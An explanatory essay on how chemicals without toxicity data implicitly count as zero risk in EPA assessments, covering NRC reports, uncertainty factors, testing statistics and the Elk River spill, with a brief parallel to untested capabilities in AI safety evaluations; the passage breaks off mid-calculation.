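# Missing defaults: how untested hazards come to count as zero risk, in chemicals and in AI

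## What a default assumption is and how one can be missing

*Science and Decisions* (2009), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with few exceptions, treated chemicals without adequate toxicity data as though they posed "no risk that should be subject to regulation". The agency had never stated this assumption, and the committee urged it to adopt explicit assumptions instead.

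The National Research Council recruits outside experts to advise the US government on scientific questions. EPA asked for the Council's 2009 review because the agency's risk assessments had become slow and contested. Its work on trichloroethylene, a solvent that researchers have linked to cancer, had dragged on since the 1980s. Risk assessors interpret research findings so that officials can use them to regulate. The Council explained that this step is needed because studies of the same hazard often conflict, and scientists can seldom study a hazard under the conditions in which people meet it. In 1983 an earlier Council committee divided the work into four steps, in a report known as the Red Book, and the 2009 committee kept them.

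### The four steps of a risk assessment

*Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, part of a 1994 Council report on EPA's methods, describes how the agency assessed the solvent methylene chloride. The first step, hazard identification, is determining whether a substance can cause a given harm. Studies of exposed people gave equivocal results, so EPA turned to animal studies. Rats and mice that breathed up to 4,000 parts per million for six hours a day, five days a week, developed tumors, but Syrian hamsters exposed to up to 3,500 parts per million did not. EPA classified the solvent as a probable human carcinogen.

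The second step, dose-response assessment, estimates how the frequency of the harm changes with the dose. EPA scaled the animal results to humans and estimated an added cancer risk of 4.1 in a million for a person who continuously breathes air containing one microgram of the solvent per cubic meter. In the third step, exposure assessment, the assessor estimates how much of the substance people take in. Suppose a million people continuously breathe air containing two micrograms per cubic meter. The last step, risk characterization, combines the earlier results. Multiplying 4.1 in a million by two, and then by a million people, gives about eight extra cancers over their lifetimes. The assessor should also convey how uncertain that figure is.

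The 4.1 in a million is a measure of potency, the added risk from each unit of dose. For carcinogens, EPA expresses potency as a slope factor, the slope of the line that relates dose to risk. For substances in air, it calls the equivalent figure a unit risk. If the potency were twice as high, the eight cancers would become sixteen, and without a potency figure nobody can calculate the number of cancers.

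For harms other than cancer, EPA normally calculates a reference dose instead, a daily dose likely to bring no appreciable risk over a lifetime, even to sensitive people. Suppose rats show no ill effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The assessor divides that dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the study does not show. Typically, the assessor divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The reference dose is then 50 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

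These factors are also assumptions, and data can replace them. EPA treats the tenfold factor between animals and humans as two factors of about 3, one for differences in how bodies absorb and clear a substance and one for how tissues react to it. In a draft assessment of the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, the agency replaced the first factor with good models of absorption and clearance, but kept the second because it had no information on differences in tissue reaction. For boron, data on how pregnant rats and pregnant women clear the element through their kidneys reduced the combined factor from 100 to 66. EPA derives no reference dose when gaps in the data would call for a combined factor above 3,000.

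### Why every gap gets an assumption

Researchers can tell cancer rates in exposed animals from those in unexposed ones only over a range from a little above 1 percent to about 50 percent. Regulators worry about risks near one in a million, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the low end of that range. The data do not show how risk changes with dose between those levels, so the assessor has to make an assumption. A step like this, which the data do not settle, is called an inference gap. EPA usually assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, so that a thousandth of the dose brings a thousandth of the risk. Another possible assumption is that there is a threshold below which the substance does no harm.

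For some chemicals, the straight line fits badly even within the range that experiments cover. In rats that breathed formaldehyde, a line drawn down from the result at 14.3 parts per million predicted 37 nasal tumors at 5.6 parts per million and 15 at 2 parts per million. Researchers observed two at 5.6 parts per million and none at 2. Even with these data, the assessor still had to assume something about whether people respond as rats do.

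The Red Book committee advised agencies to choose among such rival assumptions in advance and to publish the choice. A default is an assumption of this kind that assessors use when they lack data on the particular case. The Red Book defines it as the option that appears to be "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". Science rarely narrows the options to one, so the choice also depends on policy. EPA justified the straight line partly on the grounds that biological theory and data supported it better than any rival, and partly by its preference for the higher of several plausible risk estimates when health is at stake. The purpose of choosing in advance was to keep assessors from picking, case by case, whichever assumption gave the politically convenient answer.

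An agency can replace a default when it has good enough data on a substance, though people may disagree about what counts as good enough. For methylene chloride, EPA had followed its default of scaling from animals to humans by body surface area. Later research suggested that the tumors came from a breakdown product, and that the pathway producing it is less active in human tissue than in mice. EPA cut its estimate from 4.1 to 0.47 in a million, which reduces the eight cancers in the example above to about one. At least one published analysis then argued that the model behind the new estimate was so uncertain that a cautious agency should have raised its estimate.

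An agency could try to avoid choosing an assumption by reporting every plausible one with the risk that follows from it, but the National Research Council warned in 2009 that the resulting range might be too broad to help anyone decide. The agency could also say nothing. Adam Finkel, who sat on both the 1994 and the 2009 committees, explained why this still amounts to a choice in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the 1994 report. A scientist in doubt can reserve judgment, but a regulator who does so leaves things as they are, and so acts exactly like one who has judged the present balance of costs and risks to be right. Finkel was arguing for cautious defaults, on which the 1994 committee could not agree, but this point holds for any degree of caution.

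The 2009 committee took its own illustration from statistics. Analysts commonly treat two variables as independent when they know nothing about how the two are related. That may well be reasonable. It also fixes the correlation between them, which could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, at exactly 0.0. The choice can matter a good deal. Take two uncertain quantities, each with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and add them. The standard deviation of the sum is √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation:

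| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 |

An analyst who reports 1.41 and never mentions correlation has entered a value for it all the same.

### Explicit and missing defaults

An explicit default is an assumption that an agency writes down in its guidelines, with its reasons. EPA's cancer guidelines state that tumors in animals indicate that a substance can have carcinogenic potential in humans. Because that assumption is written down, researchers can challenge it with evidence. They did so successfully for kidney tumors that several substances, including unleaded gasoline, cause in male rats but not in females. The researchers traced the tumors to a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and that nobody has detected in humans. In 1991 EPA published criteria under which its assessors could disregard such tumors. Some scientists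 thought another mechanism, which might also operate in people, was at least as plausible, but both sides knew which assumption was in dispute.

A missing default is an assumption that assessors rely on in practice but no guideline states, so there is no written statement to challenge. The term comes from the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which described missing defaults as "hidden assumptions" that ignore important sources of variability. In its clearest example, EPA's guidelines did not mention that some people are more susceptible to carcinogens than others, so the agency's calculations treated all humans as identical.

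The 1994 committee considered that scientifically implausible. It cited work by Dale Hattis and colleagues, who had gathered human data from 61 studies on six factors that probably play a part in cancer, such as how fast cells repair their DNA. They estimated that the most sensitive 1 percent of people might be 36 to 50,000 times as susceptible as the least sensitive 1 percent. Their calculation also assumed zero correlation, in this case among the six factors, but they stated the assumption. If people who are more susceptible on one factor tend to be more susceptible on the others, the true spread is wider.

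In 1994 the committee recommended that EPA identify every default it used. The 2009 committee, chaired by Thomas Burke of Johns Hopkins, took up the term and found missing defaults so ingrained that EPA might as well have chosen them openly. For example, EPA acknowledged concern about cancer risk from exposure in the womb, but its default methods did not calculate that risk. EPA also used standard rodent studies to represent a lifetime of human exposure, although those studies dose the animals only as adults and miss late old age. The committee was particularly concerned about what it called the untested-chemical assumption, under which chemicals without adequate toxicity data are treated as needing no regulation.

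A missing default may turn out to be sound once somebody examines it, and some may overstate a risk. Leaving an item out of a total is different, because a cancer risk cannot be less than zero and the omission can therefore only make the total too low or leave it unchanged. Suppose that well water contains three chemicals. Assessors put the lifetime cancer risk from the first at 3 in a million and from the second at 2 in a million, and they have no figure for the third:

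3 + 2 = 5 = 3 + 2 + 0

Skipping the third chemical gives the same total as entering its risk as zero, even if nobody involved believes the chemical is harmless. If its true risk were 20 in a million, the true total would be 25, but an official whose limit is 10 would have approved the water because the calculated total was 5. A footnote could disclose the gap, but it would not change the number that the official compares with the limit.

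### Why the question arises for AI

Developers of AI models meet similar gaps when they judge whether a new model is dangerous. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform a task, here usually a dangerous one such as breaking into a computer network. Elicitation is testers' use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out what the model can do. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that all three frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer applies stronger security and tighter controls on deployment.

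A test of an AI model, like a study of rats, gives a result for the conditions in which it was run. The evaluation group Apollo Research has observed that models which fail a task without tools or supporting software often succeed with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), reviewing that work, concludes that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation describes only a test set-up. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic grading, can overstate as well as understate what a model does in use, because they favor tasks that are easy to specify, easy to optimize for and cheap to run.

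*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that safety evaluations rarely measure how much a model adds to the harm a person could already do with conventional tools. The developer must still decide whether to release the model. If its safeguards take effect only when a test finds a capability, an untested capability counts the same in that decision as one the model lacks.

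## How an untested chemical comes to count as no risk

In 2009 EPA had rules about when data were good enough to support a calculation. A chemical whose data fell short got no number in the assessment, though no rule said that untested chemicals were harmless. The National Research Council described how this happened for cancer and for other harms.

### How a chemical drops out of the cancer calculation

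EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) gives assessors five labels for the evidence on whether a substance causes cancer. Three are for substances with some sign of harm: "carcinogenic to humans", "likely to be carcinogenic" and "suggestive evidence". The fourth, "not likely to be carcinogenic", is for substances that robust studies have cleared. The fifth, "inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential", is for everything else.

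The "inadequate" label covers chemicals that nobody has studied, chemicals on which studies of equal quality contradict each other, and chemicals whose negative results are too weak to clear them. EPA expects that further studies would generally teach assessors more about these chemicals.

The label affects the next step, dose-response assessment. EPA generally carries out this step for substances that are carcinogenic or likely to be. It generally does not attempt it on suggestive evidence, though it may do so to rank hazards or to decide what to study next. When the information is inadequate, it generally skips the step, and the chemical gets no slope factor. At low doses, EPA usually calculates the risk as

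risk = slope factor × exposure

so the assessor has nothing to multiply, however carefully somebody has measured the exposure. By assigning no potency, the National Research Council wrote, EPA "implicitly treats it as though it poses no cancer risk".

The chemical may still appear in the Integrated Risk Information System, EPA's database of toxicity values. If researchers have studied its other effects, EPA lists values for those but gives no estimate for cancer. Someone who finds a reference dose there could easily assume that EPA has fully assessed the chemical.

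The committee allowed for a few exceptions and named one, the dioxin-like compounds. Assessors estimate the potency of a little-studied compound in this group from well-studied ones of similar structure. EPA's guidelines also let assessors give an untested substance the label of its class if the class is well defined and the substance acts the same way as the other members. If a substance causes harm through a breakdown product, they can give it that product's label. But a label doesn't include a slope factor, so assessors still need a way to estimate potency.

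### How a chemical drops out of the calculation for other harms

For harms other than cancer, the assessor needs a reference dose, and EPA doesn't set one for lifetime exposure unless somebody has dosed animals or observed people for a substantial period. If such a study exists, the assessor divides a dose from it by up to five uncertainty factors. These factors allow for differences between animals and people, differences among people, a study shorter than a lifetime, a study in which even the lowest dose did harm, and kinds of study that are missing. Each is normally 10, so multiplying all five would give 100,000.

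EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) recommended a limit of 3,000 on the combined factor. Before the limit, the combined factor for a reference dose could reach 10,000. The staff panel that wrote the document called it a review and not guidance, but by 2009 the Research Council's committee was describing the limit as EPA's practice.

An invented example shows the effect of the limit. Four chemicals each did no visible harm to rats at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and people take in 0.02 milligrams per kilogram a day of each. The chemicals differ only in how much they have been tested. EPA often applies a factor of 3 if either a birth defect study or a two-generation reproduction study is missing, and 10 if both are. The last column shows the hazard quotient, EPA's term for exposure divided by the reference dose. A quotient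 above 1 means that people take in more than the reference dose.

| Studies available | Combined factor | Reference dose (mg/kg a day) | Hazard quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime study, birth defects, reproduction | 100 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Shorter study, birth defects, reproduction | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Shorter study, birth defects | 3,000 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Shorter study only | 10,000 | none | none |

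As the evidence gets thinner, the reference dose falls and the hazard quotient rises, until exposure to the third chemical exceeds its reference dose. The fourth chemical has the least evidence and no hazard quotient, so exposure to it can't be counted as exceeding a reference dose. Under the older maximum uncertainty factor of 10,000, it could have had a reference dose of 0.003 and a quotient of about 7.

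The panel had sensible reasons for a limit. The five factors overlap, so multiplying them all exaggerates the uncertainty, and a chemical that needs all five probably has too little data for any reference dose to mean much. These are reasons to distrust the number, but not to think that the chemical is safer than the one in the row above. Yet it passes a check that the better-studied chemical fails.

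### What the blank does to a decision

The committee's finding covered EPA's air, drinking-water and hazardous-waste programs. One example was Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up contaminated land. The committee observed that exposure and risk assessments at Superfund sites tend to depend mainly on a fairly short list of chemicals with good data, and that chemicals outside the list often "carry no weight in decision-making".

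Suppose people living near a waste site drink water containing four chemicals, and assessors have slope factors for only two of them.

| Chemical | Lifetime cancer risk |
|---|---|
| A (tested) | 3 in a million |
| B (tested) | 2 in a million |
| C (untested) | no figure |
| D (untested) | no figure |
| Reported total | 5 in a million |

As with the well water earlier, the blanks may make the total too low, and they also affect the choice of remedy. One treatment plant would remove A and B for $2 million, and another would remove all four chemicals for $5 million. If the blanks count as zero, both plants prevent a risk of 5 in a million, so the cheaper one looks better. But if the true risk from C is 30 in a million, the cheaper plant leaves most of the risk in the water.

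EPA could reply that its estimates for tested chemicals already err on the high side. In a 2004 staff paper that the committee cited, the agency said that adding up cautious estimates for a mixture overstates the risk by a factor of two to five. The true risk from A and B would then be between 1 and 2.5 in a million, so C and D together could add 7.5 to 9 in a million, instead of 5, before the true total passed the limit of 10. That gives some protection, but the amount depends on how far EPA overstated the risk from A and B, not on how toxic C and D are.

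The blank can do more damage when one chemical replaces another. In a second invented case, a factory's solvent exposes each of 200,000 neighbors to a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, which amounts to two extra cancers. A regulator considers requiring the factory to switch to a solvent that nobody has tested. The new solvent has no slope factor, so its risk adds nothing to the calculation:

benefit of switching = 2 cancers − no figure = 2 cancers prevented

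The regulator has evidence only about the old solvent, so the calculation counts the switch as removing all of the old solvent's risk. If the new solvent's true risk is 3 in 100,000, it will cause six cancers, four more than the old one would have. A third solvent, tested and found to carry a risk of 2 in a million, would look worse than the untested one, because the calculation would subtract 0.4 cancers from its benefit and nothing from the untested solvent's.

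The committee concluded that under this assumption it is "not possible to meaningfully evaluate net health risks and benefits" when one chemical replaces another. In the example, the old solvent's risk estimate includes whatever caution EPA built into its defaults, such as assuming that risk falls in a straight line from high doses to low ones. No such caution is applied to the new solvent, whose risk is left blank. The committee advised EPA to apply its defaults consistently when comparing chemicals. It also suggested that, where EPA had to set priorities, it could start with chemicals likely to replace those facing stricter control.

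### Whether "zero" is the right word

The committee described EPA's practice in phrases of different strength: "no cancer risk", "no risk of cancer worthy of regulatory attention" and "no risk that should be subject to regulation". The last is a weaker claim than "zero risk", because an official can accept that a chemical carries a small risk and still think it too small to regulate.

Whether "zero risk" is the right phrase depends on how an official uses a missing risk estimate. When the official is checking whether a single chemical exceeds a limit of 10 in a million, leaving it unregulated gives the same result as finding a risk of 0, 4 or 9 in a million. When the official adds or subtracts risks, as at the waste site and the factory, the missing estimate counts as exactly zero, so "zero risk" describes the arithmetic accurately. It would be wrong as a description of what EPA's assessors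 believed, and the committee did not accuse them of believing it.

A chemical without a number also differs from one that officials have given a low priority, and from one that studies have cleared:

| Status | What stands behind it | What it adds to a total |
|---|---|---|
| No number | Little, weak or conflicting evidence | Nothing |
| Low priority | A judgment that other chemicals need attention first | Nothing, until somebody estimates the risk |
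| Finding of safety | Robust evidence, such as negative studies in both sexes of two animal species | Nothing |

EPA applies even a finding of safety only to the conditions that the data support. A chemical may be unlikely to cause cancer when people swallow it but still be a concern when they breathe it in.

An official who looks only at the total cannot tell these cases apart. The difference matters again if missing data lead the agency to act, for example by ordering tests, setting a temporary limit, or requiring officials to explain in writing why they are going ahead without a figure. In its guidelines, EPA does ask people to read the written account of the evidence rather than rely on the label alone. A careful reader would learn from that account that the data are inadequate, but the calculated total would stay the same.

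The committee discouraged EPA from routinely reporting that the risk from a chemical "may be as small as zero" unless scientific evidence made that reasonably plausible. By that standard, an assessor needs evidence even to mention zero as a possibility for a tested chemical, yet an untested chemical enters the total as zero without any evidence.

### EPA's own rule about negative studies

EPA had already written in its cancer guidelines that a study finding no extra cancer in a group of exposed people is generally not enough, by itself, to show that a substance poses no cancer hazard. EPA explained that such studies often have little power to detect an effect and tend to cover restricted groups, such as healthy workers. A study of exposed workers would miss, for example, the rare vaginal cancer that the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol causes in about 1 in 1,000 women whose mothers were exposed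 to it during pregnancy.

EPA gives negative animal studies more weight, but it wants negative results in at least two suitable species and no other information pointing toward cancer. Even then, it warns that standard animal studies generally cannot detect a tumor rate below about 10 percent, and that arsenic, which clearly causes cancer in people, has little or no effect in animals.

If a study that found nothing does not show that a substance is safe, neither does the absence of studies. Under EPA's guidelines, neither earns a chemical the label "not likely to be carcinogenic". But a chemical with one weak negative study and a chemical with no studies can both get the "inadequate information" label, and then neither gets a slope factor. EPA's caution about negative evidence prevents a false finding of safety in hazard identification, but it does not change the calculated total cancer risk,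 because a chemical without a slope factor adds nothing to it.

The guidelines mention a partial remedy, which is to calculate how large a risk a negative study could have missed. Suppose that 50 rats receive 100 milligrams per kilogram a day for life and none develops a tumor. If the true tumor rate at that dose were 5.8 percent, the chance of seeing no tumors in 50 rats would be

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

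The study therefore gives good grounds for rejecting rates above about 6 percent, but little information about lower ones. If the risk falls in a straight line from that rate to zero at zero dose, the highest plausible slope is 0.058 ÷ 100 = 0.00058 for each milligram per kilogram a day. For a person who takes in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day, the upper limit on the risk is 5.8 in a million, before adjusting from rats to people.

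A ceiling on risk is a poor substitute for an estimate, and adding up the ceilings for dozens of chemicals would greatly exaggerate the danger. But the ceiling does show why it is odd to count an untested chemical as adding nothing to the total, when even a chemical that produced no tumors in a cancer study could still carry a risk of nearly 6 in a million.

### Other assumptions of the same kind

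The committee listed five other missing defaults in the way EPA worked out how risk depends on dose. Three of them came up earlier: no cancer from exposure in the womb, standard rodent studies as a stand-in for a lifetime of human exposure, and equal susceptibility among people at the same stage of life. EPA assumed that its straight-line method was enough to cover differences in susceptibility, but it did not calculate them. The remaining two were:

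- People are equally susceptible at every age to carcinogens that EPA has not established as mutagens, meaning substances that cause lasting changes in DNA.
- Substances for which EPA does not assume a straight line at low doses act independently of a person's other exposures and state of health.

Several of the five assumptions work like the blank for an untested chemical. Cancer from exposure in the womb would be an extra term in a sum, so omitting it has the same effect as entering 0. A difference in susceptibility between children and adults would be a multiplier, so omitting it has the same effect as entering 1. If children were three times as susceptible as adults to some carcinogen, an assessor who made no adjustment for age would understate their risk by a factor of three. Such assumptions are easy to overlook because nobody has to choose the 0 or the 1.

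### How to find a blank in an assessment

An auditor can look for hidden values of this kind by asking six questions.

1. *Which items were present at the start and are missing from the results?* At a waste site, the auditor can compare the chemicals that the laboratory detected with those in the table of risks. A chemical that the laboratory never looked for will be on neither list, so the auditor also needs to know what the site's former users made, stored or dumped there.
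2. *At which step did each item drop out, and why?* Having no studies, having studies that conflict, and needing a combined factor above 3,000 are different problems, and they call for different remedies.
3. *What value does the calculation give the missing item?* A missing term in a sum counts as 0 and a missing multiplier as 1. In a check against a limit, a missing figure has the same effect as any value that passes.
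4. *Does a guideline state that value and give reasons for it?* If no guideline does, the value is a missing default.
5. *How large would the true value have to be to change the decision?* At the waste site, with a limit of 10 in a million, C and D would have to add more than 5 in a million between them. The auditor can work this out without knowing anything about their toxicity, and can then ask a toxicologist whether such a figure is plausible.
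6. *Would the decision be the same if thorough studies had cleared the item?* If it would, the assessment is treating missing data as a finding of safety.

Asking the last question would have revealed the problem in both invented cases. If studies had found chemicals C and D safe, the total at the waste site would still have been 5 in a million. If studies had found the new solvent safe, the calculated benefit would still have been two cancers prevented.

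The committee recommended that EPA search its own methods in this way. It asked the agency to identify the important places where a missing default bridges an inference gap, examine the basis for each default, and consider alternatives where the basis was too weak. It also asked EPA to work toward replacing the implicit defaults with explicit ones. The committee gave priority to chemicals without enough data for a dose-response assessment and to differences in people's susceptibility to cancer. For those chemicals, it proposed starting from the range of potencies found among tested ones. It thought EPA had enough information to begin with cancer and a few other harms, and that a complete system would take 10 to 20 years.

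## How many chemicals are untested and how often tests find harm

The risk hidden by treating untested chemicals as harmless depends on how many chemicals lack data and how many of those would prove harmful if tested. Researchers have counted the chemicals without data many times since 1984, but they have only indirect evidence about the share that would prove harmful, and nearly all of that evidence is about cancer in rats and mice.

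### Counts of chemicals without data

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, made an early and much-cited count in 1984. Its committees combined US lists of pesticides, cosmetic ingredients, drugs, food additives and industrial chemicals into a list of about 53,500 different substances. They drew a random sample of 675, then drew 100 to examine closely from those with at least a minimum of toxicity data. According to the National Academies' *Data Evaluation* chapter, they decided which of 33 kinds of test were needed for each substance given its uses, looked for reports of those tests, and judged whether the work was good enough to support a hazard assessment.

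The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* chapter estimates that a complete assessment would require further testing of 82 percent of drug ingredients, 90 percent of pesticide ingredients, 95 percent of food additives, 98 percent of cosmetic ingredients and essentially all industrial chemicals. These estimates are rough because the committees examined only 15 substances in each of the first four groups and could not see companies' confidential data. They judged that about 80 percent of the acute tests, which look for harm soon after a brief exposure, were good enough not to need repeating, compared with between 33 and 50 percent of the long-term tests.

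In 1998 EPA studied the chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of more than a million pounds a year. It searched public sources for six basic kinds of data: acute toxicity, chronic toxicity, effects on reproduction and development, mutations, toxicity to wildlife, and what becomes of the chemical in the environment. *Chemical Risk Assessment* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, gives the results for 2,863 chemicals. Seven percent had all six kinds of data, 50 percent had some, and 43 percent, or about 1,230 chemicals, had none.

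Ten years later, a group of EPA scientists searched data from more than 200 public sources for 9,912 chemicals, mainly industrial chemicals made in large or medium amounts, pesticide ingredients and drinking-water contaminants (Judson, Richard and colleagues, 2008, *The Toxicity Data Landscape for Environmental Chemicals*). They found that 26 percent had been evaluated for cancer, 29 percent for harm to development and 11 percent for harm to reproduction. About 59 percent had some hazard information, but that could be as little as a manufacturer's safety data sheet.

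The newest US figures come from EPA's *Scientific Support and Standard Methods*, a December 2024 draft on a faster way to assess chemicals. Of the 42,377 industrial chemicals then in active commerce, 28,903 were on the public list. Federal agencies had finished assessing fewer than 2 percent of those 28,903 for health harms other than cancer. The share was 9 percent for industrial chemicals that researchers have found in human blood and 20 percent for those found in sewage sludge.

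A chemical without an assessment may still have been through animal tests. EPA estimated that somewhere around 1,000 to 2,700 chemicals on the public list had studies in which animals swallowed repeated doses, but no assessment based on them. Adding the higher figure to the 2 percent with assessments gives

(578 + 2,700) ÷ 28,903 ≈ 11 percent

so roughly nine in ten had neither. Testing them all by the traditional method is out of the question. *Ames mutagenicity, structural alerts of carcinogenicity, Hansch QSAR parameters* (2018) puts the output of the National Toxicology Program, the federal program that runs most of the government's animal cancer studies, at 594 two-year studies since 1976. That is about 14 a year. Even with a different chemical in every study, the public list would take about 2,000 years.

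The European Environment Agency estimated in 2019 that about 100,000 chemicals were on the European market. It considered around 500 of them well characterized and around 70,000 poorly characterized, based on information about both their hazards and exposure to them.

### Why the counts differ

Part of the disagreement is about which chemicals to count. In 2001 the US inventory of industrial chemicals had more than 70,000 entries. About 15,000 remained after excluding polymers, which EPA considers unlikely to be a significant concern, and chemicals made in amounts of 10,000 pounds a year or less. Judson and colleagues' list includes some substances that hardly need testing, such as milk, which is an ingredient of some pesticide products.

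The definition of "tested" matters as much. *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap* (Applegate and Baer, 2006), a paper for an advocacy group that favors stricter regulation, collects several counts from the late 1990s. All of them measure how many high-volume chemicals have a full set of basic data.

| Count | Share with a full set |
|---|---|
| Environmental Defense Fund, 1997 | 29% |
| Chemical Manufacturers Association, in reply | 47% |
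| The same industry study, as critics read it | 9% |
| EPA, 1998 | 7% |
| Allanou and colleagues, 1999 (Europe) | 14% |

The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* covered 100 chemicals and checked only for tests relevant to mammals. EPA also required data on wildlife and environmental fate, which many chemicals lack even when someone has tested them on rats. The critics of the industry study counted only publicly available data. A secret test may inform the company that paid for it, but it doesn't help a regulator or neighbor who can't obtain it.

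EPA's 2 percent in 2024 is lower than the other figures mostly because it is the share of chemicals assessed rather than tested. An assessment is the last stage, after the tests, and takes EPA from 18 months to several years. This share is more relevant to the waste site problem in the previous section, because an official there needs a reference dose or a slope factor and can't do much with rat studies alone.

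### How often cancer studies in rodents find harm

The surveys above did not count how many of the tested chemicals proved harmful, but other researchers have done so for cancer. Gold, Slone and Ames (1998), in *What Do Animal Cancer Tests Tell Us About Human Cancer Risk?*, reviewed a database of 5,152 experiments on 1,298 chemicals. About half of the chemicals tested in rats or mice caused cancer in at least one experiment. In studies by the National Toxicology Program and its predecessor at the National Cancer Institute, the figure was 200 of 384, or 52 percent.

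The share of chemicals that test positive depends on how many experiments are counted. Gold and colleagues counted a chemical as positive if the researchers who ran at least one experiment on it judged that it caused cancer. Among the program's chemicals, 39 percent were positive in rats, 40 percent in mice, and 52 percent in at least one of the two species. *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws* (Manuppello and Willett, 2008) later reviewed more than 500 of the program's studies and found about the same rate, with over half of the substances, 259 in all, causing cancer in at least one group of animals.

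This rate can't be applied directly to untested chemicals, because cancer studies are slow and expensive and researchers have reason to spend the money on chemicals they already suspect. Gold and colleagues report that program staff sorted the chemicals in 379 completed studies by the original reason for testing them. The numbers of positives here are calculated from the published percentages.

| Main reason for testing | Chemicals | Positive | Rate |
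|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of cancer | 253 | about 172 | 68% |
| Mostly wide exposure or high production | 126 | about 26 | 21% |
| All | 379 | about 198 | 52% |

The 52 percent is an average of two very different groups, and its size reflects how many suspects the program chose. With suspects making up one chemical in ten instead of two in three, the same rates would have produced

0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 21% ≈ 26 percent

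which is half the published figure, with no change in how dangerous any chemical is.

### Objections to the selection explanation

Gold and colleagues doubted that the rate was high because researchers chose to test chemicals they already suspected. They argued that researchers looking for likely carcinogens would mostly pick mutagens, since 79 percent of the mutagens in the database caused cancer in rodents, compared with 49 percent of the other chemicals. But about half of the chemicals tested were not mutagens. Drug companies try to avoid developing drugs that might cause cancer, and mostly drop those that cause mutations in bacteria. Even so, 117 of the 241 drugs with published animal cancer results tested positive.

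Gold and colleagues also questioned whether anyone can pick carcinogens reliably. In 1990 several experts predicted the results of 40 cancer studies before the program ran them, and were right 49 to 75 percent of the time. For 27 of those chemicals, the program's own labels of "suspected" or "not suspected" were right 81 percent of the time, better than any of the experts, which Gold and colleagues found odd. Hindsight may explain some of the difference, because the staff assigned the labels after the studies were finished. If the staff remembered a few chemicals that tested positive as more suspicious than they had seemed before testing, the true rate of positive results among unsuspected chemicals is higher than 21 percent.

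Predictions from a computer program also suggest a high rate. The program, which predicts carcinogenicity from a chemical's structure, predicted that 46 percent of 140 chemicals picked at random from two reference books would cause cancer in a standard study. This evidence is weaker than it looks because such programs learn from chemicals that researchers have already tested, so any bias in what the researchers chose can carry over into the predictions. The chemicals in a reference book are also not a sample of what people are exposed to.

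People who think the true rate is low have often cited a series of mouse experiments from 1969. Innes and colleagues tested 119 chemicals, chosen mainly because they were the most widely used pesticides of the time, and judged only 11 of them, or 9 percent, to be carcinogens. But they used 18 mice in a group, where 50 is now usual, and stopped after 18 months instead of 24. If a chemical gives tumors to 10 percent of animals, the chance that a group shows none at all is

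18 animals: 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15 percent

50 animals: 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent

Other researchers later retested 34 of the chemicals that Innes had not found carcinogenic, and 16 of them caused cancer. Innes had marked 16 of the 34 as inconclusive, and 6 of those were positive on retesting, compared with 10 of the other 18. Inconclusive results therefore don't account for most of the new positives. The 34 were not a random sample either, but the retests make 9 percent hard to defend as an estimate for all chemicals.

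On balance the selection effect seems real, since hindsight alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 68 and 21 percent. Gold and colleagues' objections support the claim that 21 percent is too low more strongly than the claim that 52 percent is right.

### What a positive or negative result means

A chemical that causes cancer in a rodent study may pose little danger to people at the doses they encounter. Researchers give the animals close to the highest dose the animals can tolerate. Gold and colleagues argue that such doses can kill cells, and that the extra cell division needed to replace them itself promotes cancer. A low dose might not have these effects. They therefore see a positive rate near half as a sign that the test is poor at identifying human hazards.

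Manuppello and Willett, who worked for the animal-rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, counted 259 positive substances. The National Toxicology Program had later classified only 89 of them as known or probable human carcinogens, and EPA had classified 40. Manuppello and Willett took the difference as evidence of false positives. Some of the unclassified substances surely were false positives, but agencies classify only the substances they have reviewed. Counting all the others as false alarms treats a missing review as a finding of safety.

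Animal tests can also err by missing carcinogens. The usual study begins several weeks after birth and ends after two years. *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens* (Huff, Jacobson and Davis, 2008) proposed starting in the womb and continuing for 30 months or until the animals die, to catch carcinogens that the present design misses. Manuppello and Willett replied that older animals also develop more tumors spontaneously. The National Toxicology Program's *Definition of Carcinogenicity Results* gives much the same caution about negative results as EPA's cancer guidelines.

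### The Elk River spill

A spill in West Virginia forced officials to set a safe level for a little-tested chemical in drinking water almost overnight. On January 9, 2014, a Freedom Industries tank leaked about 10,000 gallons of a coal-washing liquid, which reached the Elk River just upstream of the intake for Charleston's drinking water. The liquid was mostly 4-methylcyclohexanemethanol, or MCHM. Officials told about 300,000 people not to drink, cook with or wash in the water.

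The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no long-term study to work from, and none on pregnancy. What it had was a four-week study from 1990 by the manufacturer, Eastman, in which rats showed no ill effect at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. CDC divided that dose by the usual two factors of 10, for differences between animals and people and among people, and by a third 10 because the data were so thin:

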